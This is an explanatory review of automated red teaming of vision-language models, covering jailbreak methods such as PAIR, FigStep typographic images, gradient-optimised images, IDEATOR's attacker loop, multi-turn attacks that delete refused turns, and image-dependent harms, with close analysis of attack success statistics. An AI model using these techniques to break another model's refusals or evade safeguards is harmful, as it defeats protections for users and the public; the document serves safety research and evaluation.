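# Vision-language models as automated red teamers that refine jailbreaks against other models

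## What it means for one model to red-team another

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most large commercial chatbots are now VLMs. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and can test how reliably they refuse by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. People did this by hand at first. From 2022 researchers used language models for some of the work, and by 2024 a VLM could carry out the attack by writing a text prompt, requesting an image to go with it, reading the other model's reply and trying again.

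*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate the Soviet Union. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products", and *STAR* (2024) adopts this definition. It covers much more than getting a model to answer forbidden questions, though most automated red teamers focus on that.

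### How an image reaches a language model

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Developers enable the model to accept pictures by adding a vision encoder, which converts a picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a small connecting network, which converts those vectors into the format of word embeddings. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called "visual tokens", together with the text tokens.

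The connector can be very simple. In the open model LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), it is a single matrix $W$. It turns the encoder's features $Z_v$ into the language model's input, $H_v = W Z_v$. The first stage of training changed only $W$, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Qwen3-VL, a much later open model, follows the same plan with a more complex connector. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, and further features from three levels of the encoder go directly into the first three layers of the language model.

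This design doesn't guarantee that a model that has learned to refuse a written request will also refuse the same request when it appears in an image. Much of the research on attacking VLMs starts from this weakness.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, including toxic material. Later, in preference training, people rank or score possible replies, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Harmlessness is among the criteria, so the model learns to decline requests that could hurt someone, but it still retains what it learned in the first stage.

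A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, give a formal version. Let $Q^*$ be a prohibited query, $Q^{jail}$ the rewritten query, $M$ the model, and $O$ a function that returns 1 when a reply achieves what $Q^*$ was after. The rewriting counts as a jailbreak attack if

$$\Pr[O(Q^*, M(Q^{jail})) = 1] > \Pr[O(Q^*, M(Q^*)) = 1].$$

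The definition uses probabilities because models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt may fail once and work the next time. It also sets a baseline, the chance that the target model would have answered the plain request anyway, which can be large for weakly trained models.

Researchers only partly understand why refusals fail. Peláez-González and colleagues list three possible reasons. First, helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and a clever framing can lead the model to comply. Second, preference data cannot cover everything the model learned in the first stage of training, so some of it stays unprotected. Third, where preference data are sparse, small changes in wording can be enough to avoid a refusal. Images fit the second explanation best, because a connector can add a new kind of input after most of the refusal training is over.

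Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the target model. *SoK* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs, read the outputs, including refusals, and adapt the next attempt. White-box access adds the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient shows how a tiny change to each part of the input would change the probability of a given output, so an attacker can use it to compute an attack instead of guessing one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) adds a grey-box category for attackers who can see some internal signals, such as token probabilities, but not the weights. Companies that sell access to a closed model generally offer outside testers black-box access.

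### The parts of an automated red teamer

An automated red teamer for VLMs has four parts. The attacker model receives one harmful request as its goal and writes the attempt. An image generator, often a diffusion model that works from a text description, produces the picture. The victim model is the one under test. The judge, a person or another model, reads the victim's reply and decides whether it is harmful. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the reply and revises the attempt.

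Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals for which the judge records at least one success within the allowed attempts:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{goals with a judged success within the query budget}}{\text{goals attempted}}.$$

The query budget is the number of attempts allowed per goal. In a loop, it equals breadth (the number of fresh starts) times depth (the number of rounds in each start, including the first). A victim with an ASR of 90% after one attempt per goal is much easier to jailbreak than one with the same ASR after ninety attempts, so an ASR means little without its query budget. ASR also depends on the judge.

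Before any system combined all four parts, researchers designed attacks by hand, computed them with gradients, or had a model write them. *IDEATOR* (2024), one of the systems that later combined all four, groups earlier attacks on VLMs in much the same way. The first model-written attacks used no images.

### Language models that write the tests

In 2022 red teaming a chatbot still mostly meant paying people to provoke it. Anthropic released 38,961 recorded attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Perez, Huang and colleagues had tried replacing the human writers with a language model a few months earlier, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The model generated questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers.

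Given only a one-line prompt, the first model produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies. To raise the rate, Perez and colleagues showed the question writer examples of earlier questions, favouring those that had worked, then fine-tuned it on the successes, and finally used reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because the model had learned to repeat one trick. Judged by success rate alone, it would have seemed the best of the four methods, even though it explored the least.

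The set-up also differs from a jailbreak loop. The target was a language model steered by a hand-written prompt, and the test was whether ordinary conversation would lead it to say something offensive, without any particular forbidden request. The model that wrote the questions received feedback in bulk, through examples and training, and never reworded a question in response to the refusal it had caused.

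Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) supplied that step in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Their method, PAIR, gives an attacker model a goal and asks it for a prompt. The victim answers the prompt, and the judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, then writes a short assessment and a new prompt. Only the attacker's context includes earlier attempts, so the victim receives each prompt as a new conversation. Chao and colleagues tested 100 goals, running 30 streams of three rounds for each, with a limit of 90 queries per goal.

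| Victim | ASR | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none |

The averages behind the title's "twenty queries" leave out the goals on which PAIR failed, each of which used up all 90 attempts. Including them brings the mean to about 20 queries per goal for Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, and about 58 for GPT-4. Both are still far below the roughly 256,000 queries per goal used by GCG, a gradient attack on text that Chao and colleagues ran for comparison and that had a 56% success rate on Vicuna. PAIR also did little refinement, since three rounds allow at most two revisions in any one stream. Chao and colleagues ran many short streams instead of a few long ones because they had found that this worked well.

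The target models in the table are long obsolete, but PAIR is still in use. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses it as its black-box attack. PAIR's attacker model could not generate or view images.

### Images designed by hand

Meanwhile, other researchers were finding that a VLM might answer a request in an image that it would refuse as text. FigStep demonstrates this most plainly. Gong and colleagues render the request as text inside an image (a typographic image) and send it with the same innocuous text prompt each time. The attack takes a single turn and needs no feedback from the victim model or knowledge of it. Across six open models, it reached an average attack success rate of 82.5%. Gong and colleagues attribute this to visual embeddings that match the language model's in meaning but aren't covered by its safety training.

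*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turned a similar idea into a test set. GPT-4 wrote harmful questions, and the researchers extracted the key phrase from each, converted it into images, and reworded the question to refer to the image instead of using the phrase. This produced 1,680 questions across 13 scenarios, each with three images, for a total of 5,040 text-image pairs. On the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate rose from 41% with text alone to 72% with images that combined a generated picture and rendered text.

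That average combines scenarios with very different results. Several involve requests for legal, financial or medical advice, which the model gave about 80 to 90% of the time even without an image. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% without an image to 77% with one.

A third dataset, RTVLM, shows that red teaming can cover much more than jailbreaking. In *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) designed only 400 of the dataset's 5,200 items as jailbreaks. The rest test whether a model is misled by false premises, discloses private information, reads CAPTCHAs or treats faces differently by race and gender. The dataset has no overall ASR. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with vision, graded most of the replies out of ten, including its own, and received the highest score. Human graders also ranked it first.

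Fixed sets like these are cheap to run and test every model on the same items, so researchers keep building them. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on a newer set, whose labels record how severe each harm is and how well the text and the image each conceal it. But a fixed item can't adapt when the victim model refuses, so a person has to devise a new attack. Gong and colleagues did this when they created a separate variant of FigStep for GPT-4V and its successor GPT-4o.

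### Images computed from gradients

The other early route to a hostile image needed no human ingenuity about content. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, took 66 hateful sentences $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and searched for the image $x$ that made an open VLM most likely to produce them:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid x).$$

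The attack started from random noise or a photograph of a panda and adjusted the pixels over 5,000 steps. The finished image brought out hateful sentences and, when placed before other harmful requests, also made the model comply with many that it would otherwise have refused. Pixels suit this kind of search because their values can change almost smoothly, while changing a token means replacing it with a different one. The equivalent attack on text took about twelve times as much computation.

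Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can try optimising the image on an open model and sending it to the closed one. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on more than 40 open VLMs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised against, but hardly ever worked on another unless the two were near-copies. *Mosaic* (2026) again finds that gradient-made images do worse when the surrogate model and the target come from different families, and commercial VLMs seldom have a matching open model.

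### GPT-4 against GPT-4V

By late 2023, researchers could refine text in a loop and use images to defeat refusals. *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (Wu, Li and colleagues, November 2023) seems at first to combine the two. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to attack GPT-4V. The attacker wrote a jailbreak prompt, and if GPT-4V refused, its reply went back to the attacker for another try. Wu and colleagues describe the attacker as GPT-4 in one place and as GPT-4V itself in another.

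The resemblance is partial because the attacker neither made nor changed the image, a photograph of a celebrity, and the only forbidden task was to name the person shown. Direct requests never worked. The automated prompts had a 59% success rate in English over 100 photographs, counting any real name as a success even if it was the wrong one, and human edits raised the rate to 99%. The automated prompts' success rate was 5% in Chinese and zero in Thai.

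The loop also relied on the victim model's confidential system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which a black-box tester normally lacks and which the researchers had first extracted from GPT-4V. Without it, the attacker found no working prompt within the two rounds allowed. The success rate with it is uncertain, since Wu and colleagues report both 39% and 27% as the share of runs that produced a jailbreak within two rounds.

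This was an earlier case of a model refining jailbreaks against a VLM from its refusals, and possibly of a VLM doing so against itself, but the model did not compose the image. The claim in *IDEATOR* to have built "the first red-team VLM designed to target VLMs" is therefore fair if a red teamer has to devise both the image and the text, but doubtful if refining the text is enough.

Two systems from 2024 produced both the text and the image for an attack. Arondight trained a language model to write harmful queries and linked them to malicious images. IDEATOR used a VLM with no extra training to write a text prompt and an image description, which a diffusion model turned into an image. The VLM then revised the prompt and the description based on the victim model's reply.

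## How the attacker and the victim exchange messages

IDEATOR is a good system for studying the loop because all of its parts are ready-made models. In its main experiment, MiniGPT-4 is both the attacker and the victim, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generates the images. MiniGPT-4 is an open VLM from 2023 built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

### One round, and the next

The attacker model starts with standing instructions that contain its role, the goal and a worked example of how to respond to a refusal. They also require its output to be a JSON object (labelled text fields that a program can read) with three fields: a short analysis of the victim's last reply and what to change, a text prompt, and an image prompt. A program can then send the text prompt to the victim as written and the image prompt to the diffusion model, without human involvement. *IDEATOR* treats the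 analysis field as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

Write $G$ for the goal, $M_A$ for the attacker, $M_V$ for the victim and $D$ for the diffusion model. In the first round the attacker has no image to look at and no reply to analyse, so it produces only a text prompt $P_t$ and an image prompt $P_i$:

$$M_A(\varnothing, G) = \{\varnothing,\, P_t^{(1)},\, P_i^{(1)}\}, \qquad I_1 = D(P_i^{(1)}), \qquad R_1 = M_V(I_1, P_t^{(1)}).$$

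From the second round on, the attacker works from the previous image and the previous reply, and adds an analysis $A_n$:

$$M_A(I_{n-1}, R_{n-1}) = \{A_n,\, P_t^{(n)},\, P_i^{(n)}\}, \qquad I_n = D(P_i^{(n)}), \qquad R_n = M_V(I_n, P_t^{(n)}).$$

The attacker receives the generated image as well as the victim's reply. A diffusion model may draw something other than what the description asked for, and a text-only attacker such as PAIR's could not detect the mismatch.

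The second formula slightly simplifies the system. It no longer includes the goal, but the goal remains in the attacker's instructions, and a program repeats it alongside each of the victim's replies before passing the reply to the attacker. The formula also shows only the latest image and reply, while in the accompanying description the attacker sees all the victim's earlier replies.

### Starts and rounds

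A single chain of revisions can get stuck on a bad idea, so IDEATOR runs several. With breadth $N_b$ and depth $N_d$, the algorithm in *IDEATOR* does the following for each goal:

1. Begin a new start. Give the attacker only the goal and get a first text prompt and image prompt.
2. Generate the image, store the image-text pair, send the pair to the victim and record the reply.
3. Give the attacker the last image and reply, get a revised pair of prompts and repeat step 2, until the start has had $N_d$ rounds.
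4. Go back to step 1 until there have been $N_b$ starts, then return all the stored pairs.

The main experiment used seven starts of three rounds each, for a total budget of 21 queries. The attacker carries no information from one start to the next.

IDEATOR's algorithm has no judge inside the loop, so the attacker sees only the victim's reply and has to assess for itself how well the attempt worked. PAIR's attacker also receives a score with each reply. IDEATOR's algorithm, as written, has no stopping rule either, so it makes all 21 attempts even if the first one works. This suits the aim of collecting many different attacks, but it leaves unclear how the queries needed for a success were counted.

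### Who remembers the conversation

In *IDEATOR*, as in PAIR, each attempt reaches the victim as a new conversation, with no record of earlier refusals. The exchange, which the paper describes as a multi-turn conversation, is therefore multi-turn only for the attacker.

In a true multi-turn attack the victim remembers too. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing such attacks on text models, define the victim's reply at turn $t$ as

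$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_{t-1} = \{(q_1, r_1), \dots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\},$$

where $q_t$ is the attacker's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything that both sides have written so far. IDEATOR's victim has no $H$. This changes which failures a red teamer can find. An attacker facing a victim with memory can spread a request over several messages, none of which looks harmful alone. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn tests for text models, contains prompts of this kind, which are benign as single messages but work as jailbreaks within a conversation. The success rate also rose with the number of turns. IDEATOR would miss such failures at any budget.

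Each successful IDEATOR attack consists of one image and one text prompt, so a tester can send it again to the same model, or to a different one, without rebuilding a conversation. IDEATOR relied on this when it tested the pairs on other models and turned the method into a benchmark.

### The main test

The researchers picked 100 goals at random from the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used list of requests for dangerous or illegal help. They read the victim's replies themselves because automated judges tend to inflate the success rate. They counted a success only when the harmful content was relevant and usable. They also ran earlier attacks on the same goals.

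| Attack on MiniGPT-4 | Access to the victim | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 35% |
| GCG (text) | white-box | 50% |
| MM-SafetyBench | black-box | 66% |
| Optimised image (Qi and colleagues) | white-box | 68% |
| GCG-V (GCG adapted to images) | white-box | 85% |
| UMK | white-box | 94% |
| *IDEATOR* | black-box | 94% |

UMK uses the victim's gradients to optimise an image and then an accompanying text string, and it reuses the pair for every request. IDEATOR reached the same attack success rate as UMK without the victim's weights or gradients, and without training examples.

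However, *IDEATOR* gave its own method up to 21 attempts per goal, while it describes the earlier kinds of image attack as "one-shot". With a single attempt its method succeeded on 45% of the goals, well below MM-SafetyBench's 66%, and it needed three rounds to match that (68%). The result therefore shows that an attacker without access to the weights can match a strong white-box attack if it can query the victim repeatedly, but not that its individual prompts are as good. UMK does its heavy computation before the first query, so which attack costs less depends on the prices of computation and queries.

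The baseline has a similar problem. MiniGPT-4 answered 35% of the requests with no attack, apparently with one try each, and some of the others might have worked on a second or tenth try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by sending Llama 2, a text model, the same 50 unaltered AdvBench requests 100 times each. Their model judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it found at least one success for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand put that figure near 42%. They recommend giving the plain request the same query budget as the attack. Without that control, an unknown part of the rise from 35% to 94% comes from repeated tries alone.

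A second test used 40 instructions in four categories. IDEATOR scored between 67% and 100%, ahead of UMK in two categories and behind it in two, but with so few instructions, one or two replies can decide which attack leads in a category. A test with AdaShield-S, a defence against attacks that hide a request in the structure of an image, is more informative. On MiniGPT-4, the defence cut FigStep's ASR from 69% to 37% and MM-SafetyBench's from 66% to 37%, but IDEATOR's only from 94% to 84%. This is roughly what one would expect when the defence targets a fixed type of image and the attacker can generate other types.

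### Fresh starts against revisions

Most of the machinery in IDEATOR exists so that the attacker can learn from a failed attempt. To find out whether it does, one can use the results for different numbers of starts and rounds, which *IDEATOR* also reports:

| Rounds per start | 1 start | 3 starts | 5 starts | 7 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
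| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

The attack success rate rises with both breadth and depth, which the researchers take as support for combining them. But more attempts would raise it even if the attacker ignored every reply, so it is more useful to compare breadth with depth at a similar number of queries.

The top row contains no feedback at all, only fresh starts. If each attempt on a goal is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, then, as Nguyen and colleagues set out, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

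$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

One attempt succeeded on 45% of the goals. If every goal were equally hard, seven fresh attempts would succeed on $1 - 0.55^7 = 98.5\%$, but the observed figure is 85%. Sampling error in the 45% can't explain the gap, since even a true rate of 35% would give 95%.

The likely explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. The easy ones fall in the first attempt or two, and after that most of the effort goes into goals with a low chance of success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a model. Each goal has its own success probability $\theta$, and these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected ASR after $N$ independent attempts is then

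$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] \approx 1 - C\,N^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for large } N,$$

where $C$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means many very hard goals, and progress slows accordingly. In the special case $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the expected ASR is exactly $N/(N+1)$. Even this crude assumption, which nobody fitted to the data, comes much closer to IDEATOR's results than equal difficulty does:

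| Fresh starts | Observed ASR | Every goal at 45% | Goals spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 64% | 83% | 75% |
| 5 | 78% | 95% | 83% |
| 7 | 85% | 98.5% | 88% |

The same pattern appears in much larger experiments on text models. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. They also found that one attack could have a lower ASR than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) finds an even more uneven spread across goals. Attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals, rarely for a long tail of others, and never in 100 attempts for a large share. A Beta curve alone could not represent this spread, so the study's model includes a separate group of goals with no chance of success.

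This matters for judging feedback, because a revision has to beat the real return on another fresh start, which is well below what the simple formula predicts. IDEATOR's table allows four comparisons in which the budgets are equal or nearly so:

| More starts | Queries | ASR | More rounds | Queries | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 starts × 1 round | 3 | 64% | 1 start × 3 rounds | 3 | 68% |
| 5 starts × 1 round | 5 | 78% | 3 starts × 2 rounds | 6 | 76% |
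| 7 starts × 1 round | 7 | 85% | 3 starts × 3 rounds | 9 | 80% |
| 7 starts × 2 rounds | 14 | 92% | 5 starts × 3 rounds | 15 | 90% |

Revision did better only in the first comparison, by four goals out of 100. If the two results came from separate samples of goals, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.7 points, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. In the other three comparisons, using more starts did slightly better with fewer queries. Seven fresh starts without feedback scored 85%, compared with 80% for three starts of three rounds.

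The success rates give one hint that the attacker did learn something. Within a single start, the first round succeeded on 45 goals, the second on 10 of the remaining 55 (18%) and the third on 13 of the remaining 45 (29%). With blind repetition, the rate should keep falling because the remaining goals are harder each time, but it rose in the third round. That rise amounts to only about five goals, since the third round would still have succeeded on eight at a rate of 18%.

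These results do not prove that feedback is useless. The attacker was a small model from 2023 with at most two revisions, and a stronger one might make better use of a refusal. All the cells cover the same 100 goals, so the four comparisons are not independent, and goal-by-goal outcomes would give a sharper test than the totals. The table also lacks the most informative control, 21 fresh starts. The even-spread rule predicts 95% for that control, compared with 94% for the full system, but this is an extrapolation from a rule that runs a few points high throughout. The table does show that an attacker that never reads a reply can achieve most of IDEATOR's high ASR.

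*IDEATOR* reports an average of 5.34 queries per successful attack, but the table also casts some doubt on that figure. As worded, this average excludes the six failed goals, as PAIR's did, and including them at 21 queries each would raise it to $(94 \times 5.34 + 6 \times 21)/100 \approx 6.3$. But if the attempts ran in the algorithm's order and the table comes from the same run, the successes averaged at most 4.7 queries, even with each coming as late as the table allows. Counting each failure as 21 queries would then put the average over all 100 goals between 4.4 and 5.7. The published 5.34 may therefore already include the failures, or it may come from a different run. Either way, five or six queries per goal is few for an attack of this kind.

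Experiments on text models also suggest that the number of starts matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rewriting attack on Vicuna, and it succeeded on 64% of the requests with five separate streams of up to five revisions each, but on only 16% with one stream. Using one stream also cut the maximum number of replies from 25 to 5, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer streams from that of fewer replies. Still, a fixed template sent five times without revision succeeded on 66%, far more than the single stream of revisions. This fits the earlier choice by Chao and colleagues to run PAIR in many short streams.

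### What a multi-turn attacker should remember

When the victim remembers the conversation, it is even harder to tell whether the attacker is learning or just getting more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker for text models, succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the difference to the attacker gradually steering the conversation and wearing down the victim's defences. But five independent attempts at 35% would succeed $1 - 0.65^5 = 88\%$ of the time if all requests were equally hard. Requests almost certainly vary in difficulty, so repetition alone would do worse than 88%, and the conversation may well have helped. The two published rates aren't enough to measure how much it helped, because the five-turn attacker also had four more chances to succeed.

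Zhang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by running five multi-turn attacks under common limits. They first ran each attack with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the victim, then limited all of them to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, three of the attacks lost 20 to 35 percentage points. Of the other two, one hardly changed and one lost about six. Much of the apparent strength of the first three had come from how much searching they were allowed to do.

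Zhang and colleagues then swapped the attacks' components one at a time. Changing the component that writes each new message made the largest difference, and changing the one that repairs failed messages made a moderate one. The repair component doesn't account for all the influence of feedback, because the two best message writers also used the conversation so far, so the victim's replies affected their next message even when nothing had failed.

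In October 2026, Novikova, Huang and colleagues tested more directly, in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, whether the attacker and the victim should remember the same things. Their attacker holds a real multi-turn conversation with a text model. After each reply, a judge model gives a risk score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the system deletes the latest exchange from the victim's conversation. This is possible with black-box access because the program calling the model usually sends it the whole conversation each time and can leave parts out. The attacker keeps a summary of what it tried, why it failed and what remains open. After a limited number of retries, the system accepts a turn even without a higher score.

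This places the method between the two kinds of dialogue described above:

| Method | What the attacker remembers | What the victim remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh starts | nothing | nothing |
| *IDEATOR*, within one start | earlier rounds | nothing |
| Ordinary multi-turn attack | the whole conversation | the whole conversation |
| Novikova and colleagues | a summary, including rejected turns | accepted turns only |

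Every method in the study was limited to 20 queries per run, including deleted turns. Against GPT-4o, the new attacker succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench test requests in a single run, while the best competing method reached 15.6% in five runs, with up to 100 queries. To find out why, Novikova and colleagues removed parts of the system while keeping the query limit per run fixed. The figures below are averages over two pairings of a test set with a victim model, and they count a request as successful if any of five runs succeeded.

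| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full system | 51.1% |
| No summary, but the attacker learns why each turn failed | 48.3% |
| Failed turns vanish for the attacker too | 36.1% |
| No turn is rejected | 35.6% |

The middle two rows are the most relevant comparison for IDEATOR. In both, the victim has no record of the failed turns and the attacker has the same number of retries. The only difference is whether the attacker receives feedback on why a turn failed, which adds 12 points. Repetition alone can't easily explain that gain, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of feedback than anything in IDEATOR's own table. Deleting refusals from the conversation gained almost nothing when the attacker had no record of them either.

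The experiment is small. Results on one of the two test sets move in steps of 6.7 points, which implies that it has only 15 tasks. A single task can therefore shift the average across the two sets by 3.3 points. The summary's advantage over plain explanations is only 2.8 points, so it may be due to chance. The victims, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also old models by late 2026. A single judge model decided which turns to reject, explained the failures and decided which attacks had succeeded.

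The attacker usually seems to rely less on patient persuasion than the word "conversation" suggests. About half of its turns ended in rejection, and only 15 to 21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn. Between 68 and 94% of the multi-turn runs used up all their retries. Novikova and colleagues describe the method as limited rejection sampling with memory, meaning repeated attempts plus a record of what went wrong. They leave a comparison with repeated single-turn attempts at the same budget to future work, so the study shows that memory improves a multi-turn attacker, but not that such an attacker does better than one that starts afresh each time.

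They also found that a score above the lowest fifth of the scale made later success two to five times as likely on HarmBench, but that higher scores added little. Runs that got stuck in the top fifth went on to succeed less often (8.7%) than runs that peaked in the middle (18.8%), because under the rule, another turn had to score even higher to be accepted. The score was a good sign of whether the victim had begun to engage but a poor measure of how close the attack was to succeeding. The lack of a score may therefore be a smaller handicap than it seems for IDEATOR's attacker, which has to interpret the victim's reply itself. After a refusal, that attacker also has to work out whether the words or the picture caused it, a difficulty that did not arise in these text-only experiments.

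## What the image contributes

A tester who sees an attack succeed also needs to know whether the text or the image caused the success. *IDEATOR* examines this by testing the text and the image from its attacks on MiniGPT-4 separately.

| Part of the attack | ASR | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 85% | 5.84 |
| Text only | 86% | 7.46 |
| Both | 94% | 5.34 |

The text alone and the image alone each did nearly as well as the pair. *IDEATOR* reports that they failed on different subjects. The victim refused the text more often on crime-related topics, while the images drew out less harmful content on hate speech and self-harm. A pair may therefore succeed more often because it gives the attacker two chances. If the text and image failed independently, at least one would succeed on $1 - 0.15 \times 0.14 = 97.9\%$ of the goals. Since some goals are hard for both, the true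 figure would be lower, quite possibly around the observed 94%. So the result can be explained without any interaction between image and text, and it doesn't show whether the image did anything that more text could not have done.

### Wrapper and basis

*Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) separates two roles an image can play. An image is a wrapper when it carries a request that someone could have written as text. FigStep's typographic images are the clearest example. An image is the basis when the harm depends on reasoning about what it shows. For example, someone might upload a floor plan and ask an innocent-sounding question that the model can answer only by using the layout.

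A developer can extract the text in an image with optical character recognition (OCR), or have a model caption the image, and then pass the result to an ordinary text filter. This defence may expose a request hidden inside a wrapper, but when the image is the basis, there is no hidden request to find.

A model could do well on many older tests of VLM safety by reading the question and ignoring the picture. *VLSBench* (2024) examined existing datasets for what it calls visual leakage, where the text question already gives away the harmful content of the picture. Less than 1% of the items in those datasets were harmless as text alone but harmful when paired with the image.

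In many attacks, the image fits neither role. The text states the full request, and the image only adds context, such as a relevant scene or an official-looking document. Zhang and colleagues list *MM-SafetyBench* under wrappers in their main comparison but describe it in an appendix as "Image-as-Context", which seems the better label for images of this kind.

### Three conditions for Visual Exclusivity

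Zhang and colleagues use the term Visual Exclusivity for the threat whose basis is the image. Let $I$ be the image, $q$ the text query, $g$ the harmful goal, $M_{mm}$ a VLM and $M_{text}$ a text-only model. The judge $J$ returns 1 if a reply achieves $g$ and 0 otherwise. An item qualifies if it meets three conditions.

1. **Text insufficiency.** The query alone doesn't achieve the goal, however one words it. For paraphrases $q'$ of the query, $\mathbb{E}[J(M_{text}(q'))] \approx 0$.
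2. **Visual sufficiency.** A capable VLM that receives the image can achieve the goal, possibly over several turns: $\mathbb{E}[J(M_{mm}(I, q))] \gg 0$.
3. **Non-textual irreducibility.** A written description can't replace the image. If $D_L(I)$ is a caption or OCR transcript of at most $L$ tokens, then $\mathbb{E}[J(M_{text}(q' \oplus D_L(I)))] \approx 0$, where $\oplus$ means that the description is added to the query. The paper sets $L$ at 512.

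A typographic image fails the third condition because a transcript of it contains the whole request.

A labelled schematic is harder to classify because it contains both text and a drawing. Suppose the query is how to assemble the device shown. Without the image, the query doesn't identify a device, so the first condition holds, and a VLM that can follow the drawing meets the second. The third condition depends on what the labels leave out. Here, a transcript would list the parts but not show how they connect. Zhang and colleagues therefore count labelled schematics when the goal requires reasoning about relationships between components, and discard items that a model could answer by reading the labels.

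Applied strictly, this makes Visual Exclusivity depend on the image, the goal and the text model together. The same schematic would not qualify if the goal were only to name the parts, if the device were so well known that a text model could supply the assembly steps from the part names, or if the drawing were simple enough to describe in 512 tokens. A circuit diagram can be written out as a list of components and connections, and a chemical structure has standard notations in plain text. For such images, whether the third condition holds depends on the quality and length of the description.

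### VE-Safety

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, VE-Safety, around these conditions. It has 440 items in 15 categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The researchers collected real images by hand from the internet, including schematics, circuit diagrams, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical images. The same text query can appear with several different images, so a model has to use the image to answer correctly. Two categories, illegal activity (164 items) and physical harm (58), make up about half of the dataset and so account for about half of the weight in any overall score.

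People inspected every item, and the researchers then ran two automated checks using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the text-only model. It gave no harmful replies to any of the 440 items, either when it received the queries without images or when a detailed caption of up to 512 tokens replaced each image. Three annotators also reviewed a random 100 items and unanimously agreed that 96 met the definition.

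The automated checks are weaker evidence than they appear because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refuses. It complied on only 8.4% of the 320 test items even when it received the actual image with a direct request. A score of zero with a caption in place of the image could therefore mean that the caption lacked the necessary detail, as the third condition requires, or that the model had the detail and refused. Testing a model without refusal training would have distinguished between these explanations. The human review is better evidence that the items need their images because it doesn't have this weakness.

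### What MM-Plan's ablations measure

The same paper introduces MM-Plan, an attacker for this dataset. It is a small VLM trained to plan a whole conversation in advance. For each turn, the plan contains a text prompt and an instruction to crop, mask or blur the image, or leave it unchanged. Disabling these image operations lowered ASR from 54.4% to 36.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 46.3% to 18.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

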